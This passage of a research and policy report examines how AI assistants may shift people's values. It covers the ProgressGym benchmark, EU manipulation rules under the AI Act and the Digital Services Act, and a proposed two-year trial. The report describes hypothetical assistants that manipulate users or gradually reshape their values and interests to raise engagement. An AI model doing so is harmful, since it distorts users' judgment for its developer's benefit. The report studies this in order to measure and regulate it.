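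The framework leaves the hardest choices open, including how to measure distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could be the baseline for an AI tutor. They also accept that "no intervention" is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They have not tested the framework on people, and they call for benchmarks that measure AI's long-term effects on how people judge things.

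### Testing AI against history

History offers one baseline that AI certainly did not influence. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on the text of each century. Each of these 18 models stands in for people of its century. The researchers described each model's values with 19 scores, based on its answers to moral dilemmas and questionnaires.

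They then set three tests for methods of aligning AI. The first requires an AI to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century, and another requires it to anticipate later values. The test most relevant here simulates influence in both directions. The AI learns from simulated people, who in turn learn from its answers, and the researchers compare the result with actual history. This could show whether a training method tends to hold back moral change.

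No method was clearly best. In the test of two-way influence, one training technique scored 36.7 when used simply to update the AI to each century's values and 39.0 when also used to project trends forward. With another technique, simple updating scored 38.6, but projecting trends damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and acknowledge that their texts have little cultural diversity and that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. One likely reason for the second limitation is that they built all 18 models from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text.

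A deeper problem is that the scoring counts movement towards later values as progress, whatever those values are. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but if slavery had spread instead of ending, an AI that moved people towards accepting it would have scored well. ProgressGym can therefore help test whether an AI delays or speeds up a change, but judging whether the change was good requires other evidence.

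### What developers and the law require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that some developers must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing the code is voluntary, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

The companies and the EU are still working out how to do these assessments. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at another meeting, in July 2026, officials discussed supplementing tests before release with data on how people use models in practice. Such data would help because a test before release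 can't show the effects of a year of use. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations is a step in this direction, but it looked for signs of distortion in what users wrote and did not survey their values over time.

The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
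2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines say officials should read the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate.

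The guidelines mention effects on "value- and opinion-formation" when they explain what makes a technique subliminal. But changing someone's values breaks the law only if it leads to a harmful decision. Recital 29 of the Act singles out harms to health and finances. Mira's assistant, which gradually narrowed her interests to running and her career, would probably be legal, since she is content and no single decision harmed her. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. Two more bans began to apply in December 2026, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes them as covering child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

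The EU's Digital Services Act may be more useful to researchers. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under this law (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing risks to minors, well-being, fundamental rights and elections, among others. The listed risks don't include changes in values, so researchers would have to connect such changes to one of them.

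*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study these risks. It is unclear whether the DSA's duties cover ordinary chats as well as searches, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. Even full access to chats would not reveal what users value, so researchers would still need to survey users and, with their consent, link their answers to their use of ChatGPT.

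### A study that researchers could run

Suppose a company trains its assistant partly on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits. Researchers could recruit 8,500 of its users aged 18 to 25, whose values are probably less settled than those of older adults. In the first year, a random half would use the normal assistant, and the rest would use a version trained without rewards for users' reactions. In the second year, everyone would use the version trained without those rewards.

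Participants would complete the full Schwartz questionnaire at the start and every six months. They would also judge new moral dilemmas, take a short quiz about relevant facts and decide how much of a €50 payment to give to charity. They would consent to using either version, but the researchers would describe the study in general terms and explain its focus on values only at the end. Rahman and colleagues similarly told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing AI.

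The sample size comes from the formula above and some assumptions about what would happen during the study:

| Step | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Adjust for starting scores, assuming they correlate at 0.5 with later scores | 1,180 |
| Test four groups of values, with a stricter threshold to limit false alarms | 1,670 |
| Assume that use of rival assistants shrinks the effect by a quarter | 2,970 |
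| Allow for 30% of people dropping out | 4,250 |

If the groups' values differed after a year in the pattern that Schwartz's circle predicts, training on reactions would be the likely cause. Everyone would have the same assistant in the second year, so a difference that remained at the end of that year would have outlasted the training. The researchers could also check whether the change served the company's objective by comparing how much each group used the assistant in the second year. If people from the first group still used it more, the first year had probably made them more inclined to use it, though habit could explain this as well as changed values.

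To help judge any change, participants could write down at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret. Outside judges could also choose between anonymous descriptions of each person's values from the start and the end, without knowing which came first. This would prevent them from favouring a set of values because it was newer, but their own values would still affect their choice.

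The study could not show what AI as a whole has done to people's values, because both groups would use AI and live among others who use it. It could miss effects that depend on a whole school or town changing together, and its results might not apply to children. Finding no difference would not rule out a lasting shift of 0.05. If the study did find a shift, it would not show whether people could reverse it.

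The results would also arrive late. A study that began in January 2027 would end in January 2029. The company would probably have replaced the assistant several times by then, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to have overtaken the best human AI researchers by that date.
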